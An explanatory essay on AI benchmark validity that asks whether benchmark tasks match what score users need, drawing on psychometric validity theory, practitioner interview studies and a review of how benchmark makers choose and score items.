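# Do AI benchmarks test what their users care about? Task choice as a problem of measurement validity

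## What is a benchmark, and who relies on its scores?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to show progress, and legislators have begun to write benchmarks into law. But researchers choose most of the tasks, and the people who rely on the scores may care more about other tasks. How much that matters depends on what a score on one set of tasks can show about performance on another.

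A common use of AI can lack a standard benchmark. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) sorted the hundred most frequent occupational tasks in a dataset of more than four million prompts to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, into six capabilities. By their weighting, technical assistance, which is largely help with software, figured in 65.1% of this use. Reviewing work, such as correcting maths homework or checking the tone of an email, came second at 58.9% (a task could count under both). Model developers were already reporting scores on several programming benchmarks, including SWE-bench and HumanEval, but Miller and Tang found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work. Their figures come from a single company's chatbot, and frequency of use is only a rough guide to what people value.

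### From items to a score

An item is one test question or assignment within a benchmark. In the simplest case, it is an input paired with the output that the test's makers want, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues of about a hundred critiques of benchmarking. A task is the kind of work or behaviour that the items stand for. For example, *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, has a broad category for clinical decision support. That category includes supporting diagnostic decisions, which in turn includes the task of generating a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. An item for that task could be one patient's case with a reference list of diagnoses.

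Machine-learning researchers also use "task" in a narrower sense, in which the dataset itself defines the task. That usage hides the problem, because items that define the work cannot be a poor sample of it, as they can be in the wider sense. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a tool for searching the contents of benchmarks, gives an example. Someone who wants a model to write programming functions will find plenty of matching items, but they are heavily skewed towards Python.

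A metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. It may be the share of answers that match the reference, or the share of programs that pass a set of tests, or in speech recognition the rate of wrongly transcribed words. With the simplest metric each item earns 1 or 0 and the score is the average. If the items belong to several tasks, the same average can be written as

S = (n₁/n)·a₁ + (n₂/n)·a₂ + …

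where n is the total number of items, n₁ is the number that belong to the first task, a₁ is the system's accuracy on that task, and so on.

Suppose a hospital benchmark has 150 exam questions and 50 patient records to summarise. A system answers 135 of the questions correctly (90%) and produces 20 acceptable summaries (40%), so it scores 155 out of 200, or 77.5%. If the makers had split the items evenly, the same system with the same accuracies would have scored 65%. They gave exam knowledge three times the weight of summarising, perhaps without meaning to. Some benchmark makers avoid this by averaging within each task first and then across tasks, though giving every task equal weight is also a choice.

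A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by score. Some leaderboards don't use a benchmark in the strict sense. Chatbot Arena, for example, has no fixed set of items. Visitors compare two systems' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the ranking is based on these votes.

To judge whether a system is good enough, a score user needs a threshold on the metric as well as a score or rank. Someone has to set that threshold, and it depends on how serious the mistakes are. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) calls it a criterion.

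### Who uses the scores

A score user is anyone who bases a decision on a benchmark score. Developers do this most often. They run benchmarks throughout a model's development because the tests are cheap and quick, and a sudden drop in score can expose a mistake in the latest version. They also advertise their scores, and high scores can be expensive to get. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a well-known benchmark.

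Researchers need scores to show that a new method beats an old one, often as a condition of publication. Buyers, such as employers, hospitals and teams that build software on someone else's model, want to know which system will do a particular job and whether it will do it well enough. Regulators need to know whether a system is dangerous or meets a legal standard. The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in showing that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure, and in deciding which general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

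Journalists, analysts and international bodies also use benchmark scores to decide what to tell people about AI, and they can easily overstate a result. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, criticises the World Economic Forum for concluding that language models had passed human performance on various cognitive tasks, when they had done so only on benchmarks for those tasks.

These users need different information from a benchmark score. A researcher may only need to know that a system scoring 80 is better than one scoring 70. A hospital deciding whether to let a system draft discharge notes learns little from that comparison if both systems make unacceptable errors.

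Stakeholders are the wider group of people affected by an AI system or its evaluation. A patient whose record a system summarises has a stake in how well the system was tested, but will probably never see a score.

### What the score stands for

Most benchmark makers want their items to measure a more general construct, meaning a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability, safety or helpfulness. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that a team might measure helpfulness by how often users complete their task, how satisfied they say they are, or how experts rate the answers, and that each measure captures part of helpfulness and may miss the rest.

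Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of a test score, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. A high mark on medical exam questions may be good evidence that a system knows textbook medicine but poor evidence that it can write a safe discharge note. Psychologists have argued over such inferences for decades and developed a body of theory about them. Fodor argues that AI lags far behind, and that few benchmarks come with a substantive reason for their choice of tasks or with evidence that a high score goes along with good performance at anything people need done.

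Research focus is how much benchmark effort a task receives, counted in benchmarks, items or papers. We can compare it with what people want to check the choice of tasks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) studied 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step jobs on a computer. They matched the benchmarks' examples to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Management got 1.4% of the examples, although they estimated that 88% of management work is digital.

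An importance ranking is an ordering of tasks or risks by how much a named group cares about them, obtained by a stated method. *Physicians' greatest use for AI?* (Henry, 2025) reports a very simple one from the American Medical Association (AMA), in which 57% of the doctors surveyed named automating administrative burdens as AI's biggest opportunity and 18% named increasing what physicians can take on. The definition includes the method because different questions produce different orders. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the most common professional use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39% of respondents. Only 28% used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, yet 57% to 58% were enthusiastic about documentation tools. These tools would therefore rank lower on a list of what doctors already do with AI than on a list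 of what they would like it to do.

A mismatch here means that a task ranks high for a group of people and low in research focus, or the reverse. Medicine has been an obvious place to look for one. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), tests derived from medical qualification exams and scholarly literature have dominated the evaluation of medical language models. Such tests have little to do with paperwork. Newer benchmarks come closer. *MedHELM* bases its list of tasks on how clinicians think about their daily work, and others cover report summaries and treatment planning.

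### What practitioners do with benchmarks

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early account of how people use these scores at work. It is based on Zoom interviews in September 2024 with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their jobs or had decided against it. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy, and the group included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist.

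Everyone used benchmarks to compare models. That was often enough for the researchers, because the result they wanted was a better score. Product and policy people were warier and gave more weight to bad scores than to good ones. A bad score could stop a project (one engineer called it a "hammer blow"), but a good one rarely got a model released. One software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark.

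Much of the distrust arose because the tested task differed from the intended use. An engineer building tests for industrial customers complained that current benchmarks were "not based on the end user behaviors which are most interesting". A doctoral student working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice results did not carry over to clinical settings. Another participant had to judge safety against his own company's policy, which no public benchmark could reflect. Satisfied users tended to be those whose intended use was close to the tested task. In speech recognition, for example, the rate of wrongly transcribed words is very nearly what customers care about.

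Several participants built internal benchmarks for their own applications. The engineer with industrial customers kept his data private so that no model provider could train on it. A policy researcher had experts in the field write and revise the marking schemes. The technology officer knew of no benchmark for the kind of data his customers cared about, and said his company judged outputs by hand. Participants in all three groups thought human evaluation should accompany even a good automated test.

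Hardy and colleagues also counted the interview passages they had labelled. A benchmark result influenced a decision in 14 passages, directly determined it in 10, and made no difference in only 2. These are counts of passages, not people, and the sample included few people who avoided benchmarks altogether, but they suggest that participants as a group did not ignore scores despite their distrust. Besides the choice of tasks, participants complained about wrong answers in popular tests, leaked test data, and benchmarks that became too easy too quickly. We cannot tell from the interviews how much of the distrust would have gone away if the benchmarks had used the right tasks.

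The models that these people were choosing between in 2024 are now several generations old, and many of the tests they named no longer distinguish between the best systems, but newer studies find much the same behaviour. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed another 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, all working on products that used existing language models. At least six looked at public benchmarks or leaderboards when picking a model, mainly to shorten the list. None ran a general suite such as MMLU, a large set of academic multiple-choice questions, to evaluate a product in use, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for this. Seventeen collected feedback from users and fifteen worked with experts in the field. Twelve began with what they called vibe checks, trying the system out to see how it felt. Journalists work in a similar way, according to *Towards Real-World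 Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025), and seldom consult existing benchmarks when deciding which model to use for which task.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence on AI agents in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they studied 20 deployments in depth and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in live or pilot use. The teams in the case studies chose models by testing the most powerful ones available to them on their own work. Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluated their agents without any set of test items and expected answers, public or private, and the other five built their own. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the outputs. These choices were partly practical. Regulated fields had little public data, so a usable test set could take months to collect and label, and some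 clients' set-ups were too specific for any standard test to fit. Some of these teams therefore had no suitable benchmark to accept or reject.

The evidence on safety benchmarks is thinner and comes from the people who develop them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers were unsure whether anyone used their benchmarks as intended, or at all. Those in industry based their own safety decisions on internal evaluations instead of published benchmarks. These evaluations drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Five people recruited through the researchers' own networks and social media cannot represent the whole field, but their account agrees with what the product teams said.

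*BenchBrowser* seems to suggest the opposite. It warns that practitioners often assume public benchmarks are reliable stand-ins for their own use, though it presents this as a premise and did not measure it. The premise may still be true of people the interviews mostly missed. Nearly everyone in the interview studies builds or researches AI and can test a model on the job in question, but most doctors can't. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians said it was important to their adoption of an AI tool that a trusted entity had validated its safety and efficacy, which means they expect someone else to choose the tests and run them. The interview studies don't show how much such buyers rely on public benchmark scores.

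## Does testing the wrong tasks make a benchmark invalid?

Testing the wrong tasks invalidates some conclusions drawn from a benchmark score but not others. Suppose a benchmark consists of 500 reported bugs from open-source Python projects, and a model fixes 450 of them, scoring 90%. (SWE-bench, a programming benchmark that developers quote, works roughly this way.) People might conclude that the model is good at fixing bugs like these, that it is good at software engineering, or that it would be useful to the team that maintains a hospital's billing system. That team works in Java and spends most of its week reviewing one another's changes and finding out what the billing office wants, none of which the benchmark tests.

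The gap doesn't affect the conclusion about bugs, but it badly weakens the one about the billing team. Whether it weakens the conclusion about software engineering depends on what counts as software engineering, and people can reasonably disagree about that. This reasoning comes largely from psychology, where researchers have long had to work out what they can infer about a person from a score on a few odd tasks.

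### Validity and inference

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called it naive in one sense to ask whether a test is valid. They wrote that one validates "a principle for making inferences", and that the same test may support one inference but not another.

Cronbach and Meehl also described different ways a test's tasks can relate to what the tester cares about. The tasks may be a sample of it, as when a typist takes a typing test. This is the idea behind content validity, which is how well a test's items represent everything the test claims to cover. Cronbach and Meehl would establish it by defining the full set of possible items and sampling from it systematically. Tasks can also be useful only because they predict something the tester cares about. In their example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on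 a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

Often, as with anxiety, the tester has neither a full set of items to sample from nor an outcome that everyone would accept as the real thing. The tester then has to treat the score as a sign of a construct and check it against a theory of how that construct relates to other things. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network. In an invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This shows only that the test predicts sweating. To claim that it measures proneness to anxiety, the tester needs more evidence, such as a correlation of 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It also helps if the scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, because that makes it unlikely that the test is measuring academic ambition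 instead.

The main professional guidance is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have published it together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. The 2014 edition's definition of validity is close to the one given earlier, but it ties each interpretation of a score to a proposed use of the test. *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (Cizek, 2015) lists the edition's five sources of validity evidence: the test's content, the way test takers arrive at their responses, the internal structure of the scores, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Under this definition, the billing team needs evidence for its own proposed use, even if there is good evidence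 for another use.

### Good at these items

If the claim is only that the model can fix bugs like those in the benchmark, it doesn't matter what work the billing team does. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply the psychologists' ideas to AI, and they first distinguish two kinds of claim. A claim may be about a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, or about a construct, which can't. When a claim is about exactly what the benchmark measures, they treat construct validity as trivially satisfied.

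Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Claiming that a model answers such questions accurately requires evidence that the questions cover these subjects fairly and that the accuracy would hold up where people want to rely on it, but it doesn't require a theory of scientific reasoning. Experts selected the questions and do better on them than non-experts, which counts in GPQA's favour, although the selection may have left out some relevant topics. Salaudeen and colleagues also object to the habit of dismissing a benchmark altogether because it falls short as a test of reasoning, since it can still support a narrower claim.

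The narrow claim can be wrong for other reasons. If the model saw the 500 bugs and their fixes during training, it may do worse on the next 500. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes the equivalent in tests of people, such as a reading test with a passage some readers already know well, or a sight-reading exam with a piece the player has practised. He calls this construct-irrelevant easiness. It is a serious fault, but a benchmark could have it even if it covered exactly the tasks its users want.

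### Good at software engineering

Developers attach broad labels to narrow tests. Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce a 2024 example in which Anthropic used SWE-bench to represent agentic coding and GPQA to represent graduate-level reasoning. When a label is this broad, the tasks missing from the test can affect the benchmark's validity.

Messick names two main threats to such an interpretation. Construct-irrelevant variance means something outside the construct affects the scores, as when a history test is so wordy that it partly measures reading. Construct under-representation means the test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. Messick says both occur to some extent in every test, so finding a trace of either doesn't settle whether a test is valid.

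A mismatch between benchmark tasks and users' priorities produces under-representation only if the missing tasks belong to the construct. Reviewing a colleague's code is surely part of software engineering, so a test without it measures that ability incompletely. Knowledge of hospital billing codes isn't part of software engineering, even if the billing team cares about it most. Anyone who uses the team's priorities to argue that a test of software engineering is invalid therefore also has to show that the missing priorities are part of software engineering.

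Whether testing the wrong tasks makes a benchmark invalid depends partly on how the ability being tested is defined. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might count as a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but that American mathematics teachers' standards made it part of a broader ability called mathematical power. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two people, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the other that it doesn't. They conclude that a test user who rejects the author's theory can't accept the author's validation and has to validate the test again. Similarly, a benchmark maker who takes software engineering to mean writing code that passes tests may have good evidence for that interpretation, but a buyer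 who means something wider can't rely on that evidence.

When the construct is competence at a job, its definition depends partly on how important each task is to that job. Messick says that tasks should represent the domain as well as be relevant to it, which usually means sampling them by functional importance. He suggests judging importance by what people do in the work or by what distinguishes experts at it, and he expects these to favour different tasks. An experienced engineer may spend most of the day reading code and answering messages, but stand out from a beginner mainly by foreseeing how a design will fail. Sampling tasks by time spent would give that skill very little weight. A survey of practitioners can therefore provide evidence about content validity if its questions concern the work the benchmark claims to cover and specify which kind of importance is meant.

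A benchmark can also include a task but give it too little weight. Summarising made up only a quarter of the hospital benchmark described earlier. If summarising is half of the competence the score is meant to describe, the benchmark under-represents it, even though it contains many records to summarise.

Data can change people's minds about which tasks belong together. Cronbach and Meehl describe a hypothetical tester who builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities correlate with one another, but reaction time and two other simple measures don't, so the tester decides that intelligence consists of manipulating words. Then a block-arranging test with mimed instructions correlates strongly with the first four parts, which is evidence against the verbal theory.

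The same reasoning shows when a missing task does little harm. If models that are better at fixing bugs were also reliably better at reviewing code, a benchmark could leave out reviewing and still be a fair guide to both. Statistical comparisons between benchmarks can test for this agreement, but one or two correlations establish little, as Cronbach and Meehl show with rough arithmetic. Suppose creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant. If the creativity test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant, so the relevant share could be anywhere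 from 36% to 84%.

In AI, the doubts are greatest about constructs such as reasoning and understanding. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that popular benchmarks couldn't measure general progress, as researchers assumed they did, because any dataset covers particular tasks in particular contexts. Their examples included ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a group of language tests. Salaudeen and colleagues cite this work for its warning that overgeneralised results erode the credibility of evaluation. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found that 53.4% of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed gave evidence of construct validity.

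Salaudeen and colleagues find major gaps in the evidence that GPQA measures general reasoning. The paper that introduced the benchmark does not compare it with other explicit tests of reasoning, or give a way to distinguish reasoning from specialist knowledge and memorisation. They looked only at that paper, so later studies may have filled some of these gaps. But they also think that AI lacks an explicit nomological network, the map of relations between constructs and observable behaviour that Cronbach and Meehl wanted. Without one, it is hard to say whether a task outside the benchmark counts as "reasoning", and a benchmark's critics and defenders can both be right by their own definitions.

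### Useful to the billing team

For a claim about usefulness, the team's priorities matter directly, because they define what the model has to be good at. Let w be the share of the team's work that resembles the benchmark, a the model's accuracy on that share, and b its accuracy on everything else. The share of the team's work that the model can do acceptably is then

U = w·a + (1 − w)·b

Suppose a fifth of the team's work is fixing bugs and (generously) that the model fixes the team's Java bugs as well as it fixed the benchmark's Python ones. Then w is 0.2 and a is 0.9. If b is unknown, U could be anywhere from 18% to 98%. For a team that spends nine-tenths of its time on bugs like those in the benchmark, the same score gives a range of 81% to 91%. This calculation treats all work as equally valuable, which no team would accept, but using shares of importance instead of shares of time doesn't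 change the arithmetic.

The billing team could do better if it had a way to estimate b from a. Tasks that nobody values can still be useful if they predict performance on tasks that people do value, as in the employer's block test. A benchmark of Python bugs might predict skill at reviewing Java well enough to help choose a model, even though the tasks differ. But because they differ, the team can't simply argue that the test resembles the work. It would need to see, across a range of models, that those with higher scores review code better.

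Salaudeen and colleagues accept evidence of this kind. They agree with the psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen (2007) that a score can be valid for predicting an outcome even if nobody can say exactly what ability produces it. If a model's accuracy on olympiad problems reliably predicted its accuracy on college linear algebra, people could use one to predict the other without agreeing on what mathematical reasoning is. For GPQA they found no such evidence. To infer from a high GPQA score that a model can diagnose patients, someone would need evidence that the score reflects scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning carries over to medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning carries over to diagnosis.

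Messick makes a similar demand of tests for people. He writes that an applied decision may require specific evidence that the test is relevant to the purpose and useful in the setting, in addition to general evidence about what a score means.

### From the score to the decision

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed that testers write out their reasoning from the score to the final conclusion or decision, then look for evidence where it seems weakest. Otherwise, he warned, they would tend to gather whatever evidence was easiest to get. In the version others have since adopted, the reasoning has four steps: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators and others who use simulations, describes the kinds of evidence that support the first three. The billing team can work through all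 four steps for the 90%.

In scoring, the team concludes from the model's code that the model fixed 450 bugs. The benchmark counts a bug as fixed if the project's automated tests pass, but a repair that passes can still be wrong, or work in a way that no maintainer would accept. Suppose experienced engineers check for this by reading a sample of the repairs that passed, and find few problems.

Generalisation is the step from the model's score on these 500 bugs to its accuracy on all the bugs that the benchmark might equally well have contained. If the makers had drawn the 500 at random, the model's accuracy on all such bugs would probably be within about three percentage points of 90%. Real benchmarks are seldom random samples, so the uncertainty is larger. But if, as before, the makers chose carefully and the model hadn't seen the answers, the step holds reasonably well.

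The argument fails at extrapolation, the step from fixing bugs of this kind to doing the work that the team wants done. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, uses a school syllabus to explain the difference between the tasks that an exam might reasonably have set and the broader domain beyond them. A score most directly represents performance on those tasks, but the people who rely on it also want to know about the broader domain. For the billing team, that domain consists mostly of code review and conversations with the billing office. The team has no evidence that the model can do either, or that its success at fixing Python bugs predicts how well it would do them.

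A bigger benchmark of the same kind wouldn't help. With 5,000 random bugs instead of 500, the margin of error would shrink to about one point, but the team still wouldn't know how well the model does their own work. They would learn more from trying the model on that work. However, realistic assignments take longer to set and mark, so there will be fewer of them and the result will be less precise. If the model succeeds at 18 out of 20 week-long assignments, that is also 90%, but its long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Messick describes this conflict between depth and breadth in practical tests for people, and thinks test designers need to handle it carefully.

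The decision to buy would need further support even if extrapolation had succeeded. The hospital has to set a threshold, compare the price with the benefit, and consider what happens when the model gets a bill wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues advise people to agree on how much risk they can accept before looking at the evidence, and to ask for stronger evidence where errors could do more harm. They note that the same score and the same claim can lead to a "go" decision in one setting and a "no-go" decision in another.

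The failed step doesn't invalidate the earlier ones. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, writes that an interpretation of a score can remain valid when a use based on it is rejected, and that a valid interpretation isn't enough to justify a use. So the billing team has no reason to call the benchmark worthless. A team that repairs open-source Python projects could follow the same steps with the same score and find that extrapolation mostly holds.

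### Is relevance a question of validity?

Some measurement theorists would say that the billing team's complaint, however reasonable, has nothing to do with validity. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition, a test can be valid even if nobody cares about its tasks, just as the length of a column of mercury measures temperature very well though few people care about the length itself. Similarly, a benchmark of only Python bugs could be a valid measure of general engineering ability, if models have such an ability and it determines how many bugs they fix.

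For Borsboom and colleagues, correlations aren't enough to make a test valid, because the ability has to exist and cause the scores. This is difficult to show with a narrow benchmark. A developer could train a model intensively on bug repair, and it might reach 90% with much less general ability than another model with the same score. Adding code review and design work would help distinguish the two models. Borsboom and colleagues leave coverage out of their definition of validity, but testing a wider range of tasks is still one of the better ways to find out whether an AI benchmark meets that definition.

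Cizek objects instead that the usual definition of validity, including the one in the *Standards*, confuses what a score means with whether anyone should use it. An end-of-course biology exam may measure knowledge of biology very well, but that doesn't settle whether schools should require students to pass it for a diploma. If the requirement kept more students in school, that wouldn't show whether the exam matched the curriculum. Evidence on one question can't make up for a lack of evidence on the other, and Cizek says that nobody has produced the single combined judgement that Messick's definition calls for. Messick had drawn a related distinction in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), where he treated the adequacy of a measure as a scientific question and the appropriateness of its use as an ethical one.

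Shepard (2016) disagrees, arguing that a test's intended purpose always shapes its design, so researchers should organise validation around particular uses. She thinks Messick's later grid of interpretation and use was a mistake because it encouraged people to separate the two, when they belong together.

Cizek is persuasive about the decision to buy. A hospital might turn down an excellent model because of its price or privacy terms, and that would be no criticism of the benchmark. But "the model would do the billing team's work well" is a factual claim, and its truth doesn't depend on what the hospital decides. Cizek's own examples of questions about score meaning include whether college admission tests measure preparation for success in college, which also concerns performance beyond the test. If that is a question of validity, so is the claim about the billing team, and the tasks missing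 from the benchmark count against it.

The remaining disagreement is largely about who must supply the evidence. If the benchmark's maker claims only that the score reflects skill at fixing Python bugs, the maker needs to support only that claim, and the hospital must justify its own use of the score. For this justification, Cizek suggests borrowing methods from programme evaluation, including needs assessment and identifying everyone affected. Users' priorities would then be considered as part of justifying the use rather than as part of validity. If the maker or a model developer advertises the score as a sign of usefulness at work, they should support that larger claim themselves.

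Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether an emphasis on olympiad problems might narrow research and lead developers to overlook other essential reasoning skills. Messick argued that harmful consequences of tests of people count against validity only when they come from a fault in the measurement, such as under-representing the skill being tested. Suppose developers neglect code review because everyone quotes scores for fixing bugs. If people present those scores as a measure of software engineering, the missing tasks are a fault in the measurement, and the neglect is evidence of it. If they present them only as scores for fixing bugs, the neglect may be just as harmful, but on Messick's view it is a policy problem that a more accurate test of bug-fixing wouldn't solve.

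## How do benchmark makers choose their tasks?

Cronbach and Meehl proposed making a test representative by defining the set of all items it could contain and sampling from that set. Few makers of AI benchmarks follow this method completely. They have limited time and money, and they need tasks that a computer can mark and that today's models sometimes fail.

The best evidence on how benchmark makers choose their tasks comes from Bean and colleagues. They ran a keyword search on 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, which left 2,189. A small OpenAI model cut these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each paper kept, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the makers wanted to measure, where the items came from, how the scoring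 worked and what the makers claimed.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Wrote new items by hand, at least in part | 43.3% |
| Reused items from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| Chose items only by convenience | 12.3% |
| Chose items partly by convenience | a further 27.0% |
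| Chose items at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Choosing by convenience means taking items from whatever datasets are easy to get. The practice isn't universal. In 55.2% of the papers, the makers did at least some targeted sampling, which means they set out a range of tasks and deliberately picked items from across it. Many papers also defined what they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of all the papers had a definition that most people in the field would accept.

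These figures are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also gives two different totals for convenience sampling, 39.3% in its results and 27.0% elsewhere. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the ones developers advertise most.

### Answers a computer can check

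Of the 445 papers, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is the same as the reference. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and 17.1% had a language model judge the answers. Exact matching works for a number or a multiple-choice letter but not for a discharge note, which a doctor could write acceptably in many ways. This puts tasks with many acceptable answers at a disadvantage, regardless of how much they matter.

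Makers of agent benchmarks can check more than a multiple-choice answer, but they still need a definite outcome. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes the rules at Terminal Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. The guidelines for its third edition allow a language model as judge only in rare cases, if the task's author can show that the model essentially never makes a mistake. Bercovich, who reviews tasks for the project, once wrote a task that asked for a program that learns the meanings of words from text. A standard check is whether "queen" minus "woman" plus "man" is close to "king". Over 25 runs, "king" ranked anywhere from 1st to 40th among the closest words, and Bercovich never found a test that seemed satisfactory. Bercovich also finds it easier to verify software that produces an answer than the answer itself, which favours tasks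 that ask for code.

### Data already to hand

When benchmark makers reuse existing data, they also inherit choices made for its original purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score doesn't show whether it can handle larger ones.

Before chatbots existed, researchers often tested their methods on datasets made for other tasks. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) analysed data for 2015 to 2020 from Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine-learning research. It grouped papers by task in the field's narrow sense, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis, and checked whether each paper used a dataset made for its own task or for another one. For the median task, 57.8% of dataset use involved datasets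 made for other tasks. The median was 71.9% in computer vision but only 27.4% in language processing. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers used datasets made for that task. Researchers often used ImageNet instead, which was designed for object recognition.

Koch and colleagues don't think borrowing datasets from other tasks is wrong in itself. Some researchers added new labels to old data to suit the new task while others used it unchanged, and the catalogue doesn't separate the two. Purpose-built data was also generally available. In the median group, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for the task, but researchers used them less than the imported ones.

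Automated benchmark construction can also favor tasks that have available data. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) presents a system in which one AI agent proposes subtasks for a new benchmark and another looks for datasets to support them. If the second agent can't find any, the subtask goes back for revision. Work that leaves no public data could therefore drop out before anyone writes a test item for it.

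Sometimes the tasks that are convenient for benchmark makers are also ones that people need done. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) cites Ofir Press's criterion that a system that solves a benchmark should make a person more productive. SWE-bench meets it because fixing reported bugs is everyday work, whereas hardly anyone needs to sort sentences into 19 categories of sentiment. SWE-bench was also convenient to build, since public code repositories supply both the bugs and the automated tests for checking the repairs. Few other occupations offer similar material, which may help explain why so many benchmarks for agents involve programming.

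### What experts cost

Realistic tasks take skilled people a long time to write. For *InnovatorBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can do research on language models, 13 annotators spent between three days and two weeks on each of 20 tasks. One person would have needed about two to nine months to write them all. The benchmark also includes only problems on which a significant improvement was possible within two days, which excludes slower research.

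In *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 creators of well-known datasets, including GLUE and the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0. All of them mentioned limits on money, time or computing. They were working to conference deadlines and worried that rivals might publish something similar first. The creator of the IKEA Assembly dataset had wanted a balance of men and women but kept a mostly male collection because the team was short of time and money and didn't want to throw data away. Most interviewees worked at universities or non-profit organisations, and some of their datasets were for training models rather than testing them, so the study is only indirect evidence about companies' benchmarks.

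Some data can't be bought at an ordinary price. Koch and colleagues give the examples of medical records and self-driving car logs, which only a few institutions hold. In their sample, datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset use.

Running the test also costs money. Bercovich's favourite task asked an agent to install Windows XP inside a simulated computer, which took 30 to 60 minutes even if the agent made no mistakes. The first edition of Terminal Bench left the task out because it ran too long. Jobs that take people a week are even harder to include in a benchmark meant for many developers to run.

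### Tasks that current models fail

A test that every model passes can't rank them, so makers look for items that the best models get wrong. Terminal Bench's current guidelines exclude anything an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days. Bercovich says many tasks that seemed reasonable for the second edition would now be too easy. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, also aim to exclude anything a search engine could answer.

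Choosing tasks that current models fail makes sense for comparing models, but it can exclude tasks that people depend on. Suppose the best models summarise 98% of patient records acceptably. A benchmark maker might drop the task because their scores are so close, but a hospital would still want to know what goes wrong in the other 2%. The remaining tasks are a sample of what models currently do badly, which may not resemble anyone's work.

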